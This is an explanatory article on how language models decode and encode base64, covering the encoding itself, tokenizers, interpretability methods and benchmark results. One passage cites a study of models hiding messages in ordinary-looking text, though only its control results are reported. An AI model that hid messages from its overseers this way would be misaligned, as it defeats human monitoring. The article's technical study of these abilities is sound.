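# How language models read base64, and what it shows about their internal representations

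## Base64 and how a language model processes text

Base64 is a standard way of writing any data, including text, with only letters, digits and two symbols. Computers routinely encode and decode it, but people cannot read it. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often read it well enough to answer a question written in it. How they do this bears on whether they convert different written forms of the same content into one internal form or handle each form separately.

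In late 2023, David Noel Ng tried sending a language model a question encoded in base64. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) gives the example "What is the capital of France? Answer in Base64!", which the model receives only as `V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/IEFuc3dlciBpbiBCYXNlNjQh`. A capable chat model of that year would reply with something like `VGhlIGNhcGl0YWwgb2YgRnJhbmNlIGlzIFBhcmlzLg==`, which decodes to "The capital of France is Paris."

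Ng reports that this also worked for multi-step questions and creative tasks, but he doesn't name a model or say how often it worked. He attributes the success to the network's early layers translating the input and its late layers translating back. He adds that newer reasoning models recognize the base64 and "cheat" by using a tool, so their success is not puzzling. An undated blog post, *LLMs Understand Base64*, reports similar success with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini on "What is 2 + 3?" (`V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMz8=`) and a question about the capital of Finland. It also reports that the model sometimes decodes the question without answering it, replies in base64 without being asked to, or refuses.

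### How base64 works

A computer stores text as bytes of eight bits each, and in plain English text one byte holds one letter, space or punctuation mark. Base64 takes the bytes three at a time and splits their 24 bits into four pieces of six. Six bits can take 64 different values, and each value has its own character, so three bytes of plain text become four base64 characters. In the current standard, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the letters A to Z stand for the values 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 for 52 to 61, + for 62 and / for 63.

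Here is the word "Man" on its way to `TWFu`:

```
letters         M         a         n
byte values     77        97        110
as bits         01001101  01100001  01101110

cut into sixes  010011  010110  000101  101110
values          19      22      5       46
characters      T       W       F       u
```

Some base64 characters encode parts of two letters. In `TWFu`, the encoding of `Man`, the `T` holds the first six bits of `M`. The `W` holds the last two bits of `M` and the first four of `a`, the `F` holds the last four bits of `a` and the first two of `n`, and the `u` holds the last six bits of `n`. The letter `a` therefore has no character of its own. Changing the `M` to an `N` gives `TmFu`, where only the second character is different.

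If the number of bytes in a text isn't a multiple of three, the leftover bytes need padding. With two bytes left over, the encoder adds zero bits to complete a third character and writes one equals sign, so "Ma" becomes `TWE=`. With one byte left over, it adds zero bits to complete a second character and writes two equals signs, so "M" becomes `TQ==`. The `Lg==` at the end of the reply about Paris encodes a single full stop. Since four characters stand for every three bytes, encoded text is about a third longer than the original.

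Programs use base64 to send data through channels that accept only text. Early email systems could carry only basic English characters, so mail programs encoded attachments in base64, and web developers still use it to put small images directly into a page's code. Base64 has no key, so anyone with the table can decode it. Josefsson warns that it "does not provide any computational confidentiality" and notes that users have given away passwords by posting records of network traffic to illustrate some other problem, not realizing that the scrambled-looking text could be decoded.

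Base64 is harder for any reader than ROT-13 because the encoding of a word depends on its offset, meaning where in a three-byte group the word starts. ROT-13 is a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Man" becomes "Zna". It preserves word lengths, spaces and double letters, and "capital" is always `pncvgny`. In Ng's example, base64 encodes "capital" in two different ways. The word starts at the beginning of a group in the question and becomes `Y2FwaXRhbC`, but it starts one byte into a group in the answer and becomes `GNhcGl0YWw`. (Both spellings include characters that the word shares with its neighbours.) Hexadecimal, another common encoding, is also easier to read than base64 because it gives every byte two characters of its own. In Josefsson's test cases, "foo" is `666F6F` in hexadecimal, where each "o" is `6F`, and `Zm9v` in base64, where nothing repeats.

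### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes in detail. Given a stretch of text, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To write, it picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. The model produced the reply about Paris this way, a few characters at a time.

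A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens first. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words. Other text tends to break into smaller pieces. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook draft (2026), the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words but takes 27 tokens. Base64 strings are split even more awkwardly, because the tokenizer cuts text to fit its list of frequent chunks, without regard to base64's groups of four characters. The model receives each token as one unit rather than as separate letters, so anything it has learned about the token's spelling comes from training.

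The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each token position. The vector at a position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Before the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the token's identity. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

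Part of each layer works on one position at a time. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" to show why a network needs this: the right vector for "it" depends on a word several places back. In a simplified form, attention gives position i a weighted sum of the vectors up to and including its own:

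aᵢ = αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + … + αᵢᵢxᵢ

Here x₁ is the vector at the first position, and the weight αᵢ₁ is the share of it that goes into the sum. The weights add up to one. The network computes them afresh for every text by comparing a vector from position i (its "query") with a vector from each earlier position (its "key"). The better the match, the larger the weight. A layer does this many times in parallel, with different learned queries and keys. The sum never includes later positions, so if a group of base64 characters is split across two tokens, the network can put the halves together only at the second token or later.

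A single pass through the model's layers yields one next token. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, and the model can't write out intermediate steps within it, so it matters a great deal whether the model writes out the decoded question before answering. If it does, it gets a new pass for each token it writes, and attention can then draw on the readable words. If it goes straight to the answer, all its intermediate results stay in the hidden states. Even then, the work can be spread over several passes. Ng's sample reply opens with 32 characters that encode "The capital of France is", which mostly repeat the question at a different offset. The model doesn't have to produce anything new until `IFBhcmlz`, which encodes " Paris", and it still has no plain text to draw on at that point.

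### Four instruments for looking inside

A hidden state is a list of numbers with no labels, and researchers have several ways of finding out what it stands for.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that breaks hidden states into parts. It rests on the idea, explained in *Methodological disaster zone*, that a model stores features as directions in its internal vectors, and that these directions may overlap. The autoencoder maps a hidden state to a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the hidden state from the nonzero ones. Each number in the list belongs to one fixed direction. When training goes well, each direction is active for one recognisable kind of input, and researchers call it a feature. Naming features is a separate, error-prone step. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, lists a feature from layer 34 of Google's model Gemma 2 27B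 under the label "base64 encoding", which another language model wrote. The feature makes tokens such as "Sixty", "encoder" and "encoded" more likely, which suggests that it may respond more to English text about base64 than to base64 itself.

To use the logit lens, a researcher takes a hidden state from a middle layer, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if it came from the last layer, and looks at which words score highest. A course page from Northeastern University credits the idea to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. The method works because each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so late hidden states resemble the final one. Early hidden states resemble it less, and their readings are worse. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a corrected version, the Jacobian lens, which uses a thousand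 sample texts to estimate how a change at a given layer tends to affect the final output. The researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model copied out a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. At one word partway through the sentence, the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers. How much the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens is disputed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduced the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, while *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found the logit lens better at nearly every layer of two much smaller and older models. Even in Anthropic's own experiments, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, where one might first look for the decoding of base64.

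Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). To compare a base64 sentence with its plain text, a researcher can feed both to a model and take the cosine similarity of the two hidden states at each layer. However, the hidden states of a layer often share a large component that has nothing to do with the content. *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of comparing layers by cosine, because the shared average distorts every score unless it is removed. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of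 −1. Subtracting the average first is called centring, and without it a high score may mean very little.

In activation patching, researchers replace a hidden state with one from another run of the model and observe how the output changes. A simpler intervention sets part of the network to zero. In an example from the university slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025), a model completing "The war lasted from 1732 to 17…" gives "35" a probability of 0.40, which drops to 0.15 when one component is zeroed. To patch a model reading the encoded question about France, a researcher could replace one of its hidden states with the corresponding one from an encoded question about Italy. If the answer changes to Rome, that hidden state carried the country. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with single directions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, found "Soccer"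 in the lens, and swapped that direction for the one belonging to "Rugby", after which the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Minneker's lecture *Interpretability* (2026) separates evidence about what a network represents from evidence about what causes its behaviour. Patching supplies the second kind, whereas a feature, a lens reading or a cosine score can show that information is present in a hidden state even when the model doesn't use it.

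### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

"The model understands base64" can mean at least four things.

Understanding base64 can mean just recognising it, which is easy. The strings have no spaces, they mix capitals, small letters and digits unlike ordinary words, and many end in an equals sign. *LLMs Understand Base64* calls the equals sign an easy giveaway. Josefsson notes that the encoding also gives text a characteristic distribution of characters. A model could detect all these features without being able to tell what a string contains, much as someone can recognise written Korean without being able to read it.

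Reading base64 can mean writing out the plain text when asked. *Base64Bench* tests this skill and its reverse, with results that its author calls pretty impressive. Decoding takes real work for a network that receives tokens instead of letters, but the model can go through the string piece by piece, because each group of four characters yields its three bytes whatever the rest of the string contains. The words it has already written also help it guess the next one. Decoding doesn't require knowing what the text is about; a few lines of ordinary code can decode the question about France perfectly. Once the model has written out the question, answering it is the same task as answering a question asked in English.

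A model learns that Paris is the capital of France from a vast amount of ordinary text and hardly any base64. To answer the encoded question without first writing out the decoded text, it must connect the string `Y2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/` with knowledge it learned in a different written form. People call this connection internal translation, and it could work in more than one way. The hidden states for the encoded question might become nearly the same as those for the plain question, so that the rest of the network can process both in the same way. Or the model might recognize only "capital" and "France" from a few familiar chunks and fill in the most obvious question. Ng's example doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because those two words are enough to guess the question. "What is 2 + 3?" is a slightly harder test, since the answer depends on individual characters, but it is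 also an obvious sum to guess.

The remaining ability, answering in base64, raises the same problem in reverse. The characters of a group straddle the letters, so the model has to determine the letters before it can encode them. In `IFBh`, the F combines the last two bits of a space with the first four bits of the P in "Paris", and the B combines the last four bits of the P with the first two of the a. Some form of the answer has to exist in the network before the encoded characters are written, without a readable draft to copy from. A model may have this ability without the previous one, or the reverse. A user can ask a question in plain English and request the answer in base64, or ask in base64 and get the answer in English, as *LLMs Understand Base64* does.

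A model's base64 reply is evidence of internal translation only if the model had nowhere else to translate. If a reasoning model decodes the question in a private scratchpad, answers it there in English and then encodes the answer, its reply is not such evidence. The same is true of a model that passes the string to a decoding tool.

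## How accurately models read base64

Two tests measured models' accuracy on base64 itself. *Base64Bench*, from October 2025, measured how well models encoded and decoded when they had to answer immediately. A smaller control experiment from October 2026 let models reason first.

### Base64Bench: answers without reasoning

The benchmark contains 1,700 generated texts, 50 for each of 34 types of data. Some types are ordinary language or close to it, such as common words, error messages, web addresses and shell commands. Others are random characters in the format of identifiers, access tokens and cryptographic keys. Each text is used once for encoding and once for decoding, for a total of 3,400 items. The prompt is a simple request for the conversion, and the model returns only the converted string. No model had tools or used reasoning. OpenAI's API doesn't let users turn off GPT-5's reasoning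 completely, so GPT-5 ran on its "minimal" setting, and no reasoning tokens appeared in its output.

The score is based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Dividing this distance by the length of the string and subtracting the result from one gives a similarity. If a model writes "Pariz" for "Paris", one character in five is wrong and the similarity is 0.8. For encoding, a program decodes the model's base64 and compares the result with the original text. If the model's string isn't valid base64, the score is zero.

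When only perfect answers counted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.9% over encoding and decoding together, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.7%, and GPT-5 came next with 65.8%. When a similarity of 0.95 was enough, the two Claude models scored 91.6% and 89.7%. That threshold allows six wrong characters in a string of 130, so many of the failures were near misses. Models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) were "basically useless", and the ability began to appear at around 17 billion. Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 are missing from the results because they refused too often or set off safety filters, even though the author had made the simulated keys look less like real ones. The author suspects that these three models would have done best.

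These overall percentages depend on the mix of data types, so the breakdown by type is more informative. All but the very smallest models were good or perfect at encoding common words and technical text. Random strings were much harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters, the length of a typical login token, perfectly and encoded 42%. It was the only model to decode any random string of about 800 characters or more, and it encoded just one of that length. No model encoded a random string of about 3,200 characters or a private SSH key (about 1,700 characters, used for logging in to servers), though Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded one such key in full.

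A small error rate per character is enough to produce this steep drop. If a model gets each character right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole string of n characters right with probability pⁿ. A success rate of 58% at 130 characters implies a p of about 0.996, or one error in roughly 240 characters. The same p gives a success rate of 3.5% at 800 characters, or about two strings out of 50, and less than 0.1% at 1,700 characters. This is only a rough guide, because real errors probably cluster. Still, a model can fail on nearly every long key while getting more than 99% of characters right.

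Most models decoded base64 better than they encoded it, and the gap was large for GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 8B were better at encoding.

The author concludes that the larger models have learned something algorithmic, because nobody can guess the rest of a random string from its beginning. The small models read some common words but none of the random data, so they seem more likely to have been recalling strings they had seen. Success on random strings rules out recall of whole words and phrases, but the larger models could still have memorised a table of short pieces, which would work on any string made of those pieces.

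### Short messages with reasoning allowed

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, study how models hide messages in ordinary-looking text. As a control, they gave three models texts that contained a message openly written in base64 or hexadecimal. The models recovered nearly all of them:

| Format | Messages | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
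| Base64 | 87 | 86 | 87 | 87 |
| Hexadecimal | 56 | 53 | 55 | 55 |

The conditions were easy. Each message was a phrase of one to four words and at most 20 characters, or at most 28 characters in base64. The prompt gave these limits, named the encoding and told the model to think step by step. All three models had reasoning switched on. Claude could use up to 16,384 tokens for reasoning, GPT ran at low effort, and Gemini ran on its default setting. The recorded settings mention no tools. The scoring ignored capitals, spaces and punctuation.

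The models did slightly worse on hexadecimal than on base64, even though hexadecimal is the simpler code. The difference probably means little, since it is only a few messages and the two sets contained different phrases.

Comparing these results with the 2025 ones doesn't show whether reasoning caused the improvement. *Base64Bench* has no runs with reasoning, and the control has none without it. The models and text lengths also differ.

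Even with reasoning switched off, the model can spread the work over many passes, because it gets a new pass for each token of plain text it writes. *Base64Bench* therefore measures only how well models decode base64 into plain text and encode plain text into base64. It doesn't test whether a model can answer an encoded question with no plain text in its context.

### Harder ciphers

Models did far worse on classical ciphers in 2025. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 2,358 problems, made by encrypting 262 short texts with nine ciphers, none of them base64. The texts imitate private records, such as a sentence giving a man's date of birth and passport number. For each problem, the model saw three pairs of plain and encrypted text and had to work out the rule and decrypt a new text. Only an exact match counted as correct.

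These are the percentages solved by five of the models, for four of the ciphers and for all nine together:

| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT-13 | 83.2 | 59.9 | 73.3 | 32.4 | 1.2 |
| Text written backwards | 63.9 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 6.9 | 32.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Vigenère | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
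| All nine | 45.1 | 40.6 | 25.9 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

(The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter by a different amount, following a keyword.)

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so comparing R1 with V3 gives some idea of what reasoning contributes. R1 scored more than twice as high as V3 on ROT-13, but less than half as high on backwards text. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overanalyse simple problems.

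Part of the difficulty was identifying the cipher, which the base64 tests don't require. When Li and colleagues named the cipher in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 gained 31.8 points and o1-mini gained 14.5, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 5.3. o1 scored 47.6% on texts averaging 70 characters and 34.4% on texts averaging 182, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, from 48.7% to 47.9%. Its score would have dropped much more on the longer texts if its failures had come from occasional slips, so it seems to have handled some of the ciphers reliably and others hardly at all.

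Newer models can do far harder things with encrypted data. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) contains 191 tasks in which a model must attack real cryptographic schemes. The five models tested, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, solved a large majority of the tasks where a practical attack was already known. On the harder tier, Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a previously unreported way to recover the full key of the SpoC encryption scheme. These results can't be compared directly with the *CipherBank* scores, because finding a flaw in a scheme is a different skill from reading a scrambled sentence.

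### Encodings on top of encodings

A stacked test would apply ROT-13 to a text and then encode the result in base64. The word "capital" becomes `pncvgny` and then `cG5jdmdueQ==`. Without ROT-13 it would be `Y2FwaXRhbA==`, which a model may well have seen in training. The stacked string is much less likely to have appeared there, so recall would help less. Wrong answers could also show which step failed, since a model that replied "pncvgny" would have decoded the base64 but not the ROT-13. *Base64Bench*, *CipherBank* and the 2026 control do not test this combination.

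*Base64Bench* describes one accidental case of base64 inside base64. While inventing a sample transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro encoded a message of several hundred characters without running any code. The message contained a cryptographic key that was itself in base64. Decoding Gemini's string once recovers nearly everything outside the key. A long identifier and a timestamp are correct, but one underscore became a hyphen.

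The key came out much worse. Near its start, the original has a stretch that, when decoded a second time, gives "ecdsa-sha2-nistp256", the name of a type of key. In Gemini's version, the same stretch gives "eddradementer:". The first error is a single wrong character, `k` for `j`, which turns "ec" into "ed". Later pieces include `ZW50` and `ZXI6`, which stand for "ent" and "er:" and must be common in encoded English. This is a single example, and one of encoding, but it suggests that Gemini was partly writing common base64 sequences instead of encoding the key.

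### Fluent mistakes

Decoding can go wrong in the same way, and the mistakes are harder to spot because the output is a readable sentence. A reader of *Base64Bench* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a long, rambling text in base64 that had been damaged in copying. One Q was missing near the beginning, where the string should have `4p+QQ1RFTklEQURF`. An ordinary decoding program cuts the string into groups of four, so one lost character shifts every later group and turns the text that follows into garbage. Claude produced readable English to the end, but it gave the first word as "CANDIDATE", while the repaired string decodes to "CTENIDADE".

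The same odd word occurs again in the last line, where the string is intact, and Claude copied it letter for letter, so it could read the word. It seems to have substituted a likelier word earlier, where the characters didn't line up. It also changed "obit" to "orbit" and "nerfe cable" to "nerve cable" without comment, although those misspellings are in the source. It left "the Wab" as it was, but noted that it should probably be "Web".

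Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour with other ciphers. Models often replaced the correct word with a synonym, which means they had decrypted part of the text and inferred the rest. Chat models tended to complete or rearrange sentences, and both chat and reasoning models often got names wrong. To make guessing harder, the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 59.2% to 25.1%, and o1-mini from 24.3% to 5.8%.

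*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found a smaller gap of the same kind with a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 12 and the most favourable of three set-ups, GPT-4o got 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right. The open models in that test, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, got no texts of either kind exactly right.

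A model can also replace the text entirely with a guess. In *Rashid* (2026), a model received texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French under an unknown letter-substitution cipher, with instructions to decipher them first. It consistently guessed that the original language was English.

A question that is easy to guess, such as the one about the capital of France, is therefore a poor test of whether a model can read base64. Random strings, invented names and deliberate misspellings distinguish decoding from guessing, if someone compares the output with the source character by character.

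### Could a tool be doing the decoding?

Some sceptics say that language models don't read base64 at all. They think an ordinary program decodes it, either run by the chat service before the model receives the text or called by the model itself. This is a reasonable suspicion, because chat services can run code and decoding base64 takes one line.

The early demonstrations don't answer the objection. *LLMs Understand Base64* relies on the public ChatGPT and Gemini apps, and its examples don't show what ran behind them. The models sometimes replied in base64 without being asked, which hints that no hidden filter was decoding the input, because a model given only the decoded English would have had no cue to use base64. This isn't evidence against a decoding tool that the model calls itself, because the model would then have seen the encoded question too.

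The near-perfect scores in the 2026 control are weak evidence that the models worked without tools, since a decoding program would also get 87 out of 87. The evidence against tool use there is the recorded settings. With reasoning switched on, the result also doesn't show that the models translate base64 internally.

*Base64Bench* is stronger evidence that models can process base64 themselves. It ran the models without tools, and the errors suggest they had none. A decoding program would make no mistakes on either "Hello World" or 3,200 random characters, but the models' scores fell from near-perfect on common words to almost zero on long keys, and smaller models did worse than larger ones from the same company. A filter that decoded incoming text also wouldn't help with the encoding half of the test, where the model receives plain text and has to produce the base64. The damaged string also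 suggests that Claude didn't rely on a decoder. With a character missing, a standard decoder would have produced garbage, not just misspellings that Claude could correct.

An outsider can't completely rule out a hidden step when a company runs a model on its own servers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a cleaner check because a researcher can run the network on their own computer with no other program attached. *Base64Bench* includes two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Kimi K2, although Llama could handle little beyond common words. Researchers who record an open model's hidden states already rule out a hidden step, because they have to run the network themselves.

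## What a model must compute to decode a base64 string

To decode base64 by itself, a language model's layers have to turn tokens of varying lengths into letters, and the letters into words. This is harder for the model than for an ordinary program, which reads single characters and can count them off in fours. The model's tokens don't specify which characters they contain or where each group of four begins.

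### One word, three spellings

The word "cat" has three spellings in base64, one for each offset:

| Plain text | Offset of "cat" | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" alone | 0 | `Y2F0` |
| one space, then "cat" | 1 | `IGNhdA==` |
| two spaces, then "cat" | 2 | `ICBjYXQ=` |

At offset 0, the three letters of "cat" fill exactly one group. At offset 1, the space takes the first byte of the group, so the "t" goes in the next group. At offset 2, only the "c" fits in the first group. The three spellings don't share two characters in a row. Capitals add more variants, such as `Q2F0` for "Cat" and `Q0FU` for "CAT".

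A word's offset depends on how many characters come before it, so one extra character at the start of a text changes the encoding of everything after it. In an example from the documentation of YARA-X, a program that searches files for patterns, "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" becomes `TG9yZW0gaXBzdW0gZG9sb3Igc2l0IGFtZXQ=`. With a hyphen in front, it becomes `LUxvcmVtIGlwc3VtIGRvbG9yIHNpdCBhbWV0`.

To find "ipsum" in encoded files, the program has to look for three strings, `aXBzdW`, `lwc3Vt` and `pcHN1b`. It makes them by encoding the word with zero, one or two extra letters in front, then removing the characters that depend on neighbouring letters.

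The cutting loses information. According to the manual of YARA, the original version of the program, one of the three patterns for "This program cannot" also fits "Dhis program cannow". The problem is worse for short words. At offset 1, only `Nhd` remains of "cat", and the same three characters appear in " sat" (`IHNhdA==`) and " saw" (`IHNhdw==`). To tell these words apart, a reader needs the characters on either side, which also hold bits of the neighbouring letters.

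### How tokenizers cut base64

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a method of data compression. *LLBPE* (2026) explains it with the string `aaabdaaabac`. The method replaces the most frequent adjacent pair, `aa`, with a new symbol, Z, which gives `ZabdZabac`. It then replaces `ab`, now one of the most frequent pairs, with Y, which gives `ZYdZYac`. To build a tokenizer, developers run this procedure on a large body of text and keep each merged pair as a token. The tokenizer then splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Broken Tokens?* (2025).

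The order of a tokenizer's merges affects where it cuts a string. In an example from Sato and Sasano's *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026), a tokenizer that merges "b" and "c" early cuts "abcd" into "a" and "bcd", while one that merges "c" and "d" early cuts it into "ab" and "cd". In English, tokens don't cross the spaces between words, so a given word always gets the same cuts. A base64 string has no spaces, so the cuts inside an encoded word can depend on the characters around it, and even one base64 spelling of "cat" can be split into tokens in several ways.

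Real tokenizers cut unusual strings into pieces of uneven length. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a blog post about odd tokens, reports that the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token, while GPT-4's cuts it into "Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp". If a tokenizer cut a base64 string into pieces of those lengths, only one of the four cuts would fall between two four-character groups. Tokenizers also split numbers unevenly; in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), 127 is one token but 677 is two.

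Suppose that a tokenizer cuts `IGNhdA==` into `IG`, `Nh`, `dA` and `==`. To read " cat" from these tokens, a network that works character by character has to:

1. know that `IG` consists of an I and a G, in that order;
2. know that `IG` starts a group and `Nh` finishes it;
3. bring `IG` and `Nh` together, because the G holds the first four bits of "c" and the N holds the last four;
4. convert the characters into the letters "c", "a" and "t";
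5. assemble the letters into a word.

### Which characters a token contains

A model can learn a lot about how its tokens are spelled. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. The probe used a token's input vector to predict whether the token contained a particular letter. They reported a score of 93.7 for the 2021 model GPT-J, compared with about 48 for random vectors.

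That figure is probably too high. According to Sato and Sasano, a chart in the same paper shows that it holds only for the letter z. Over the whole alphabet, they measured an accuracy of 88% for GPT-J, where guessing gives 50%. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. When Sato and Sasano removed this clue by matching token lengths, accuracy was 84%.

Sato and Sasano also trained small models to find out where knowledge of spelling comes from. In one experiment, they replaced every letter of the training text with a random one. A model that received whole words as tokens learned nothing about spelling (50.0%), but a model with a byte-pair tokenizer still reached 58.2%. The tokenizer's merges provide some information about spelling. If it merges "b" and "c" early, for example, a token ending in "b" will rarely come before a token starting with "c", and a model can learn such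 patterns. This would work for base64 as well, since it doesn't depend on English. Kaushal and Mahowald argue that variation in how text is split into tokens also helps, because a model sees related strings split in different ways. If they are right, the uneven splitting of base64 may help models learn how its tokens are spelled, even though it makes decoding harder.

To decode base64, a model must know the order of the characters in a token as well as which ones it contains. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters to spell out tokens letter by letter. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of the tokens entirely correctly, and the weakest model, Amber, spelled 58.9%. Yet the probes could not recover most of this spelling from the tokens' starting vectors. In the three models other than Amber, they recovered the first letter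 more than 80% of the time and did worse with every later position. The rest of the spelling became readable only in deeper layers, and in LLaMA3-8B the probes' accuracy rose sharply just before the halfway point.

If the same holds for base64 tokens, a network may have to use many of its layers to identify the characters in its input before it can decode anything. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) also suggests that starting vectors leave out useful spelling information, since adding it improved models of several sizes on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

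These results don't carry over directly to base64. Hiraoka and Inui used only lower-case tokens of five letters or more, whereas a model reading base64 must also tell `Y` (value 24) from `y` (value 50) and handle digits. Their models also had a new pass for each letter they wrote, but a model that reads base64 silently has to identify every character in a token without writing anything. However, base64 tokens tend to be short, and short tokens are easier. In Sato and Sasano's main model, the probe was right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

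### Where a group begins

A network could find the start of each group by counting characters from the beginning of the string. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found a similar counting mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). They gave the model prose wrapped at a fixed width between 15 and 150 characters. To predict each line break, the model has to work out how much room is left on the line, and by the third line it does this well.

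The model starts its character count from the length of each token, which the researchers could read from the token's starting vector. Several attention heads (the parallel units that do the attention step in each layer) then attend back towards the last line break. Each head estimates the count from the number of tokens since the break, at roughly four characters per token, and corrects the estimate if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. No single head is accurate, but their outputs add up to a good estimate. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. When Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's count, the predicted line break moved, so the model uses the count to predict line breaks.

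Nobody has shown that models use this mechanism on base64, and at the precision measured so far it would be too inaccurate. Probes for the count in the early layers were typically off by about five characters. A model can tolerate some error when breaking lines, but to decode base64 it has to know the count modulo 4 (the remainder after division by four), and an error of one character would make it decode the group incorrectly. The count also gets less precise as it grows, because attention computes weighted averages, and in a string of 200 tokens one extra character changes the average token length by only 1/200.

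Line breaks in base64 would help a model keep track of where each four-character group starts. The email standards wrap base64 at 64 or 76 characters, both multiples of four, so each line starts a new group and the model could restart its count there.

The characters themselves also reveal where the groups begin. Every byte of plain English text starts with a zero bit, so the first character of a group must have a value below 32, which leaves only A to Z and a to f. For text made of lower-case letters and spaces, the limits are much tighter:

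| Place in the group | Characters that can occur there |
|---|---|
| First | I, Y, Z, a to e |
| Second | C, G, H, S, W, X, i, m, n, y, 2, 3 |
| Third | half of the 64 characters |
| Fourth | g to z, 0 to 6 |

The characters in the first row never occur in second or fourth place. In such a text, an `e` can only start a group, and a `k` can only be in third or fourth place. A few neighbouring tokens usually determine the alignment, however long the string is.

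Informal observations hint that models use such local clues. The reader of *Base64Bench* who tested the damaged string also wrote that a shift in the grouping barely affects models. A network that relied only on a count from the start of the string would incorrectly decode everything after a missing character. But a model could also recover by predicting the next words from the context.

### Joining the pieces and converting them

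Models are good at combining tokens in ways they have never seen. Zheng and colleagues split ordinary English questions and tasks into random tokens, smaller than the ones the tokenizer would produce, and tested models that had no extra training for this. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with text split into single characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

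The result supports the last step in the list better than the middle ones. A model that receives "c", "a" and "t" separately only has to put them in order, which is much easier than finding a "c" whose bits are split between a G and an N.

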